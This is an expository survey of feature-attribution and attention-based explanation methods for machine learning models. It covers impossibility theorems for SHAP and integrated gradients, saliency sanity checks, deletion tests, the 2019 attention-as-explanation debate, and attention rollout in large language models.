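The theorem concerns methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

The baseline $\mu$ can be a single reference input or a collection of inputs, such as the training data. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score it would give if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Gradients, LIME and leave-one-out are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

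Suppose a lender's model uses only the credit score $s$, rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. Let $f$ be the change in the probability of approval relative to the baseline. Here are two possible models:

$$f_{\text{up}}(s)=0.2s,\qquad f_{\text{down}}(s)=\begin{cases}0.5s & \text{if } s\le 0.8\\ 1.2-s & \text{if } s>0.8.\end{cases}$$

| | $f_{\text{up}}$ | $f_{\text{down}}$ |
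|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the applicant | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attribution | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slope at the applicant's credit score | 0.2 | −1 |
| Output if her credit score rises to 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(1)-f(0)=0.2$. SHAP and integrated gradients therefore both give 0.2 for both models, and neither shows that a better credit score would help the applicant under one model and hurt her under the other.

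The general proof constructs such pairs for any input, feature and score. The function $f_j$ describes how the model depends on feature $j$. It equals a freely chosen function $g$ while the feature stays within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value $x_j$, and follows a straight line attached to $g$ outside this range. Linearity allows feature $j$ to be considered alone, and its score is $g(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)]$ by completeness. Changing the line's slope changes the average $\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)]$ but not the model's behaviour near the input, so some slope gives exactly the desired score. Doing this once with a rising $g$ and once with a falling $g$ gives two models with the same score and opposite behaviour near the input.

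Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding, from the scores alone, whether raising a feature will lower the output. Let Sens be the lowest probability, over all models whose output would fall, that the user correctly concludes it will fall. Let Spec be the lowest probability, over all models whose output would rise, that the user correctly concludes it will rise. The theorem states that

$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}.$$

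A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is the best trade-off allowed. This limit doesn't depend on interactions between features, since the models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions. It arises because a single number that compares the input with a baseline doesn't determine how the model behaves near the input.

### What the theorem covers

The result applies to questions about a model's behaviour near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss two practical ones: whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, and whether a model is sensitive to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They assume that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest and that the class of possible models contains simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption,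 but linear models don't. They prove the result for the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the remaining ones, and leave the conditional version for later work.

Even for questions about very small changes to the input, the theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input. The gradient, by contrast, is reliable for such changes by definition. The theorem doesn't cover features with only two values, such as whether a word is in the prompt or deleted. The authors state it for continuous inputs and expect it to extend to features that take more than a few values, such as a patient's age.

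Attributions can mislead about deleted words for a different reason, though. A feature's positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose the score is $b-2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Feature $b$ adds 1 point if it arrives before $a$ and subtracts 1 point if it arrives after, so its Shapley value, which averages over both orders, is 0. But when both features are present, removing $b$ raises the score by 1 point. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem as stated doesn't cover criteria that are either kept or dropped, but the inference is still invalid because their effects can cancel in the same way.

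Sens and Spec are worst cases, and training might rarely produce the awkward models that the proof constructs. There are two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than that. The first comes from the simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a baseline with mean zero and an average of $X^n$ between one half and 1, the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of these models. The second comes from experiments with ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, which varied one feature of a test example by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and compared the changes in output with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not on images. The tabular results are more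 relevant, because the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and few people want to know about one pixel.

As a remedy, they propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. To test whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one samples values of that feature in the range of interest and runs the model on each. They prove that this works if one knows a limit on how fast the output can change. For ten watermark pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would have an over 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent change in the output caused by a 5 per cent change in the pixels, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but a single feature requires only a handful.

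The influence claim about the heart patient is even easier to test, because it specifies one alternative age. An absence claim is harder to test, because nobody knows how fast a language model's output can change as its prompt changes. Even if the answer stays the same for a hundred ages, it could change for another.

### Retrained models and correlated features

A second impossibility result has a similar name but a different subject. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, show that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if the features are collinear, which means that they are strongly correlated. They define the three terms as follows:

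- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's attributions do.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau's sense.

The argument rests on the premise that the same features can have opposite orders of importance in equally good models. For example, if two thermometers are in one room and the outcome depends on the temperature, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on thermometer A, and a run with a different random seed may produce one that relies mostly on thermometer B. Both predict well, and SHAP correctly ranks A first for one model and B first for the other. A complete ranking must put one thermometer first, and a stable ranking must be the same for both models,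 so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts the attributions of one model.

This proof, which Caraker and colleagues also verified with the proof assistant Lean, is hard to dispute. Its practical importance depends on how often the premise holds and how large the differences are. They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Their formula for the size of the effect is much less reliable. For a type of model built from many small decision trees, it implies that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one will get 5.3 times as much credit as the other. In their own measurements, trees of different depths used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other. Caraker and colleagues describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

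This result concerns retrained models rather than one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, and they define faithfulness by agreement with those values. Their scores are averages over many inputs, so they describe a model's general tendencies rather than any one decision. In their example, a lender's model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, and its top-ranked feature can change when the lender retrains it. That is a serious problem for anyone who concludes from one model that income is what really predicts default. But a rejected applicant wants to know about the model that rejected them, and the theorem doesn't imply that that model's ranking is wrong.

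The same distinction limits their remedy, which is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions and report ties where features are interchangeable. The average describes what models trained on these data tend to rely on. About two dozen of those models had no part in the applicant's rejection, so the average may not describe the model that rejected her.

The preprint also wrongly describes Bilodeau's theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties. The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have both.

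### Randomised networks

Some of the best-known evidence against attributions came from image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps that mark the pixels relevant to a classification. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. They also trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method whose maps stay the same despite these changes cannot be showing what the network learned.

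Plain gradients passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, which someone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

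Later work weakened the verdict on individual methods. Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) pointed out that most of the test images contained a single centred object. An untrained network may respond to that object too, in which case the correct map would be similar before and after randomisation. They created tasks that ruled this out. One task placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both pictures on the untrained one.

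Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found problems with the scoring. Maps score higher the more they change when the model is randomised, so a method can score well just because its maps are noisy. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomisation.

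The basic logic of Adebayo and colleagues' test still holds despite these criticisms. But a method can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the model, and passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, in its image tests, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights. SHAP and integrated gradients can pass such a test without showing which way the output will move.

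### Deletion tests

A more direct test, called erasure, deletes the top-ranked features. Binder and colleagues ran a version of it on image classifiers and got nearly the reverse of the randomisation results. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients, as did several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer.

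The usual objection to deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers the dog's head in a photograph, the classifier's confidence may fall because of the square rather than the missing head. Binder and colleagues called such images "outlier-like" and filled the gaps with a blurred copy of the original to reduce the problem. Deleting words from text similarly leaves broken sentences. Retraining the model on inputs with gaps makes the gaps familiar, but then the test is of a different model from the one that made the decision. Developers can avoid this by training on masked inputs from the start.

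This objection applies more to the interpretation of the result than to the result itself. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a grey square covers the head, the square caused the drop, but this doesn't show that the model relied on the head. Covering an equally large part of the background is a useful control because the altered image is just as odd. Replacing a feature with realistic content, such as a different age in a patient's record, is better still.

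### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods can disagree about the same model, which suggests that attributions are not plain facts about it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) made this disagreement a research topic of its own, and 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed for it had run into such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different methods give more similar explanations of them.

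Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their explanations are right. SHAP and integrated gradients agreed exactly about the two lending models, and both missed the same thing. Disagreement is also weak evidence that one method is wrong. For the score $2a+3ab$, leave-one-out gave $b$ 3 points and SHAP gave it 1.5, and both were correct because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise this point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Every method depends on choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with, so asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which choices one prefers.

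Attribution methods can also have unintended biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applied six methods to language classifiers and looked for systematic preferences for certain words or positions in the text. It argues that these preferences can come from the attribution method, the type of model or even the random seed. An analyst who explains every conflict between methods by a difference in the question will overlook such biases.

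### Attributions with a stated question

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this, but they reply that a score is meaningful and can be checked once one states which question it answers. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists what must be stated for generated text: the quantity to be explained, what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates it, and which features can receive a score.

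The choice of which tokens can receive a score can by itself change the attribution. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, integrated gradients attributes "noir" mostly to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely to come next. If only the prompt can receive a score, the top word is "black". In a test on 120 factual questions, the tokens that the model had already written received 29 per cent of the attribution and the question received 25 per cent. The question also influenced what the model had written, so its smaller share doesn't show that it mattered less.

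Misreading a heat map can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the heat map highlights the preceding words of the summary rather than the source document. The developer may conclude that the document didn't contribute to the error and adjust how the model generates text. But computing scores for the document alone, with the earlier part of the summary held fixed, might reveal a misleading sentence in the document.

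Nguyen also matches the check to the question by changing only the features that could receive a score, holding fixed whatever was declared fixed, and measuring the declared quantity. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar check on 60 language model failures. Perturbing the tokens that LRP ranked highest fixed all 60 and took about two tokens on average, while ranking by the plain gradient failed in some cases. This is good evidence that those tokens influenced the failures, if perturbing random tokens fixes far fewer.

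An attribution that states its baseline can still be true, though this does not refute Bilodeau's theorem. "Compared with a baseline credit score, this applicant's credit score adds 0.2" is correct for both lending models, but it is a mistake to read it as advice about what to do next. Bilodeau and colleagues also ask people to define the task before choosing a method, so the two sides are closer than the word "impossibility" suggests.

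For the heart patient, the evidence for the influence claim comes from repeated runs at two ages, and it would be just as strong without an attribution. The attribution helps by suggesting age as the thing to change. That saves little work in a record with nine fields, but nobody can test every passage and combination of passages in a prompt of several thousand words, so people will test the ones with high attributions. They would miss a feature like $b$ in the score $b-2ab$, which has a real effect but a Shapley value of zero.

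## The view that attention shows what a model relied on

Someone choosing which passages of a long prompt to test could also look at the model's attention weights. The model computes these while producing its output, so they require no extra runs or gradients. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, describe the hope that attention would therefore provide explanations "for free". The reasoning was that training had taught the model to focus on certain parts of its input, so those parts were presumably the ones that mattered.

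Researchers first argued about this for text classifiers, most of which were recurrent networks rather than the transformers behind today's language models. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries a memory along, so its vector $h_t$ for the word in place $t$ also contains information about other words. An attention layer gives each vector a relevance score $s_t$, turns the scores into weights and averages the vectors:

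$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_m\exp(s_m)},\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha).$$

The attention weights are the $\alpha_t$. The learned vector $\theta$ reduces the average to a single number, and the function $\sigma$ converts that number into the predicted probability $\hat y$. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two common formulas for relevance,

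$$s_t=v^\top\tanh(W_1h_t+W_2Q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_t=\frac{h_t\cdot Q}{\sqrt m},$$

where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, $m$ is the length of the vectors and $Q$ is a query vector, which in question answering represents the question. Transformers use a version of the formula on the right.

One argument for reading attention weights as an explanation is that they help produce the prediction. The prediction depends on the text only through the weighted average $h_\alpha$, so the weights affect every prediction directly, which a reason written after the prediction can't do. The weights are also never negative and add up to one, so they look like shares and are easy to show as a heat map.

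Attention weights also often look sensible. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, describe a film review that a model rates at five stars, with large weights on "loved" and "good" and small ones on "the" and "movie". In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged a model's attention sensible 88 per cent of the time, rising to 93 per cent for a version with specially trained attention. But the specially trained weights were a poor guide to which words influenced the output. A search that worked down from the most attended word took about 17 attempts to find the most influential one, which was worse than searching at random.

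### A weight is not a contribution

The last step of the classifier is linear, so one can split its score exactly:

$$\theta\cdot h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t).$$

Each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value $\theta\cdot h_t$ to the score. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3. They contribute 0.08 and 0.6. A heat map of the weights would colour the first word four times as strongly as the second, although the second contributes 88 per cent of the score.

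Values can also be negative, while weights cannot. If the first word's value were −1, it would count heavily against the prediction, but the heat map would look the same. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) therefore requires a faithful explanation to show the direction of each effect correctly, and notes that earlier tests of attention had examined only the size of the effect.

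In a transformer, a head adds up the vectors $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f$ is a learned transformation of the vector at position $j$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of these products on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives large weights to a marker that only separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's transformed vectors tended to be smaller where its weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by shrinking their vectors, with hardly any change in their weights.

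The length of a weighted vector is a better measure than the attention weight alone, but it still doesn't show how much the vector contributed to the decision. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

Even an exact contribution is measured for the vector at one position, and that vector can carry information from other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe a case in which the vector for "movie" comes 80 per cent from "movie" and 20 per cent from "the" and "good". A large weight on that vector doesn't show that the word "movie" mattered, since "good" may have supplied the part that decided the rating.

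### Different weights, the same prediction

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained recurrent classifiers with attention on ten datasets covering film reviews, news, tweets, hospital records, question answering and inference between sentences. For comparison, they trained a simpler "averaging" model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

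They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and random rankings average 0. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes the model could predict.

| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent model | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
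|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients ordered about two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. Jain and Wallace don't regard gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about importance. But leave-one-out does measure how the model's output changes when one word is removed, so these figures show that attention was a poor guide to that change.

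Part of the disagreement could be noise, since most words in a long document are irrelevant and τ includes their order. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was more than 0.2 higher on average.

They then changed the weights themselves. In one negative film review the model's largest weight was on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", and the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01. Shuffling the weights among the words at random 100 times changed this output by a median of only 0.006. Next they searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In its simplest form, the search solves

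$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_c|\hat y_c(\alpha')-\hat y_c(\alpha)|\le\epsilon,$$

where $c$ runs over the classes and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they have no overlap. For the review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and still got 0.01. On most datasets it often came close to the maximum of 0.69. Records that the model classified as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few telltale words decide those cases.

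For example, suppose the recurrent network has spread the same evidence over three positions, whose values are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give a score of 2.0 and a probability of 0.881. Weights of (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) give a score of 1.915 and a probability of 0.872. Most of the weight has moved from the first position to the third, but the probability has changed by less than the permitted 0.01.

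The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that this model answered "negative" *because* most of its attention was on "waste". The word itself may still have mattered. The experiment kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed, but deleting "waste" from the review would also have changed the vectors at other positions.

### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, leaving aside which words those vectors represent. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted ratings from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Some models applied attention to all the words together. Others applied it to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and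 Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence weights in these models.

Serrano and Smith erased an item by setting its attention weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to one, and rerunning the final classification step. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, erasing the most attended sentence usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's decision.

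That alone doesn't discredit the weights, because several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough for the label "Sports", like the redundant code words in Delaunay's experiment. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random, by gradient (how fast the decision score changes with each weight) and by gradient times weight.

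Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but usually later than removing them in order of gradient. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Sometimes the researchers could remove more than 90 per cent of the items without changing the decision. An explanation that requires a reader to consider hundreds of words at once is of little use, even if all of them matter.

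None of these orders is guaranteed to find the smallest set of items whose removal would change the decision. The experiment therefore shows that some rankings are better than attention, but not how far attention is from the best one. It also excludes documents whose label never changed, even after every item was removed.

The most informative comparison was between encoders. Decisions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, than with a recurrent one. They changed sooner still in models without mixing, where attention was generally as good as the gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agreed far better with gradients in the averaging model. So much of the problem seems to arise before the attention layer, when a recurrent network spreads the evidence over many positions. *Improving the Faithfulness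 of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes attempts to fix this, including a training objective for individual words and encoder changes that reduce repeated information.

### Weights tested with their model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. The search treated each weight as a free number, started afresh for every document, and did not produce a working model that would assign such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on recurrent binary classifiers.

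Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones and retrained the models. F1 barely fell on the two news tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect.) They dropped these tasks because a model that doesn't need attention reveals little about whether attention explains predictions.

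They also retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights hardly varied for short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but they varied a great deal for records without diabetes, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. Each heat map could still be right about its own model, as with the models that relied on different thermometers, although a heat map that depends on the seed reveals little about diabetes.

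The most direct reply to Jain and Wallace was a complete adversarial model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

TVD measures the difference in predictions, which Jain and Wallace had also limited. KL is another measure of how far two sets of weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much the training rewards a larger difference in weights. The subscripts $a$ and $b$ denote the adversary and the original model.

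Finally, they tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They froze the weights and inserted them into a simple network that processes each word separately and has to use those weights to combine the results. The table shows F1 for both kinds of network, with $\lambda=0.001$ for the adversary.

| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, uniform weights | Recurrent, adversary | Simple, uniform weights | Simple, weights from the original | Simple, weights from the adversary |
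|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversary's results confirm much of what Jain and Wallace claimed. On IMDb, it performed as well as the original model, although its attention weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.615. On diabetes, an adversary that differed as much had a considerably lower F1, but one with a JSD of 0.409 had no loss in F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that one can manipulate attention in these models, but less easily than the separate search for each document had suggested.

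The simple network performed better with the original weights than with uniform weights in all four tasks, and also better than with weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights did worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDb. So the original weights emphasised words that are informative about the correct label, and the adversary's weights mostly did not.

This doesn't establish that the recurrent model relied on those words. The test scores predictions against the correct labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such labels to measure faithfulness, because an explanation should also be accurate when the model is wrong. The weights may even encode the original model's prediction. A recurrent network reads the whole review before it assigns any weights, so if it gives more weight to words of praise in reviews it has already classified as positive, the simple network will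 easily recognise those reviews as positive.

### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. They also think alternative weights were bound to exist. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the model combines their vectors into one score. The weights must add up to one and give the same score, which makes two equations with 179 unknowns and leaves many solutions.

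Jain and Wallace anticipated part of this answer. They grant that attention might supply one sufficient reason without listing every such reason, but maintain that a model should then highlight all of them. The disagreement is partly about what a reader may infer from an explanation. If a prompt contains two code words and either alone would produce the same answer, an explanation that names only one of them is true but incomplete.

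Claiming that a model did not rely on an input requires more evidence. Suppose an attention map of the heart patient's record gives almost no weight to his age. This would certify that age played no part only if such a map were unlikely when age did matter. But the vectors for the other fields may already contain information about his age, so the map could easily look the same whether or not age mattered.

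Although alternative attention weights exist, the model computed these weights for this input, and the layer mixed its vectors in these proportions. This doesn't establish which words decided the output.

The trained adversary is a second model, so it raises the question of uniqueness in a different form. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, finding two models with the same predictions but different attention maps refutes attention as an explanation. Without that assumption, each map may correctly describe a different way of reaching the same answers. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) concludes that the trained adversary is useful for criticising Jain and Wallace's search but does not measure whether attention is faithful.

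### Whether one can change the weights alone

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention is "not a primitive". The network computes its attention weights from the same vectors that it then averages, and training adjusted all these parts to each other. Replacing the weights by hand breaks that link. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their alternative weights might be very unlikely under the network's own attention layer, and there may be no text for which the layer would produce them.

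Grimsley and colleagues turn this into a general argument using the interventionist theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if changing the first would change the second. The change must be "surgical", meaning that it doesn't affect the outcome by some other route. They hold that nobody can change attention weights surgically in models of text, and conclude that attention cannot provide causal explanations, though it may still support other kinds. A simple example gives their premise some support. If the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), erasing the first and rescaling gives (0, 0.6, 0.4), which also doubles the weights on the other two items.

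The conclusion seems too strong. A programmer can overwrite the attention weights, leave every earlier step untouched and record what happens to the output. That effect is as real as the effect of a grey square on an image classifier, and it shows how the later part of the network responds to the new weights as a set. But the network may not respond in the same way to weights it produced itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by counting only interventions that training has prepared the model for.

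Researchers who have since tested attention by intervention have reached different conclusions for different models. *CVTA* (2026) introduces a forecasting model for irregularly timed measurements and reports that erasing the three variables with the lowest weights barely changed the model's errors. It concludes that the model's attention is faithful. The test measures average error over many forecasts, so it is better evidence of how the model uses its variables in general than of how it made any single forecast. The choice of test also matters, because established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

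*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side of the 2019 debate had conclusive theoretical support. Wiegreffe and Pinter had themselves advised researchers to test attention separately for each model and task. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) supports this advice with tests of one attention mechanism in systems that detect faked voices. For replayed recordings, the attention weights had a correlation of 0.62 with the measured effect of removing each source of information. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One set of features consistently received attention on synthetic speech, but the detector made fewer errors without those features.

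## Attention maps in large language models and image generators

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, so each prediction used only one set of attention weights. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it computes 672 sets for every token it generates. Anyone who wants a single heat map has to pick a head, average the heads or combine them in some other way, and these choices can give very different maps.

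### What the weights leave out

The vector at each position represents a single token only in the first layer, because the vectors in every later layer already contain information from elsewhere in the text. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced how two language models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention first copies a representation of "not" to the position of "amphibian". Middle-layer attention then brings a combined representation, roughly "not an amphibian", to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. A heat map of those middle layers could highlight only "amphibian", and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored "not".

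Attention weights also leave out the feed-forward blocks, which can supply content that isn't in the prompt. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) cites evidence that GPT models store factual associations mainly in these blocks. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", an attention map may show that the last position drew on "Colosseum", but the step from "Colosseum" to "Italy" may not appear on any attention map.

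### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, a method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses, one averages the weights of all heads in a layer into a matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, mixes it with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies the results:

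$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}.$$

The identity matrix stands for the part of each vector that passes through a layer unchanged. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the estimated share of token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$.

For example, a two-layer model might process the tokens "not", "amphibian" and "a". In the first layer, "amphibian" gives a weight of 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to itself, while "a" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "a" gives 0.8 to "amphibian" and 0.2 to itself. The second layer's map gives "not" no weight, but rollout recovers the path through "amphibian" and gives the three tokens shares of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.60 in the final vector. The share of 0.12 still describes "not" poorly, because the word reverses the answer.

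According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), rollout assumes that the tokens' identities mix linearly in proportion to the attention weights. It therefore treats all heads as equally important, all transformed vectors as equally large, and the feed-forward blocks as having no effect. Value-weighted attention, which Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT as the lengths of the weighted vectors, drops the assumption about vector size. It works for a single head or a whole block of heads, but it describes one layer at a time, so tracing a token through the network still requires a rule for linking the layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what rollout's matrices encode, not for how the model's vectors change.

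Because rollout uses only the attention weights, it gives the same map for every possible next token. A doctor would get the same map whether she asked why a model said "no" or what supports "yes". *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on generative models, which it was not designed for, and compared it with a method that changes the attention to parts of the input and observes the effect on the output. On questions about text passages, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the other method. On images the figures were 43.6 and 65.5, and rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches. These scores measure agreement with parts of the input that people had marked as relevant, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

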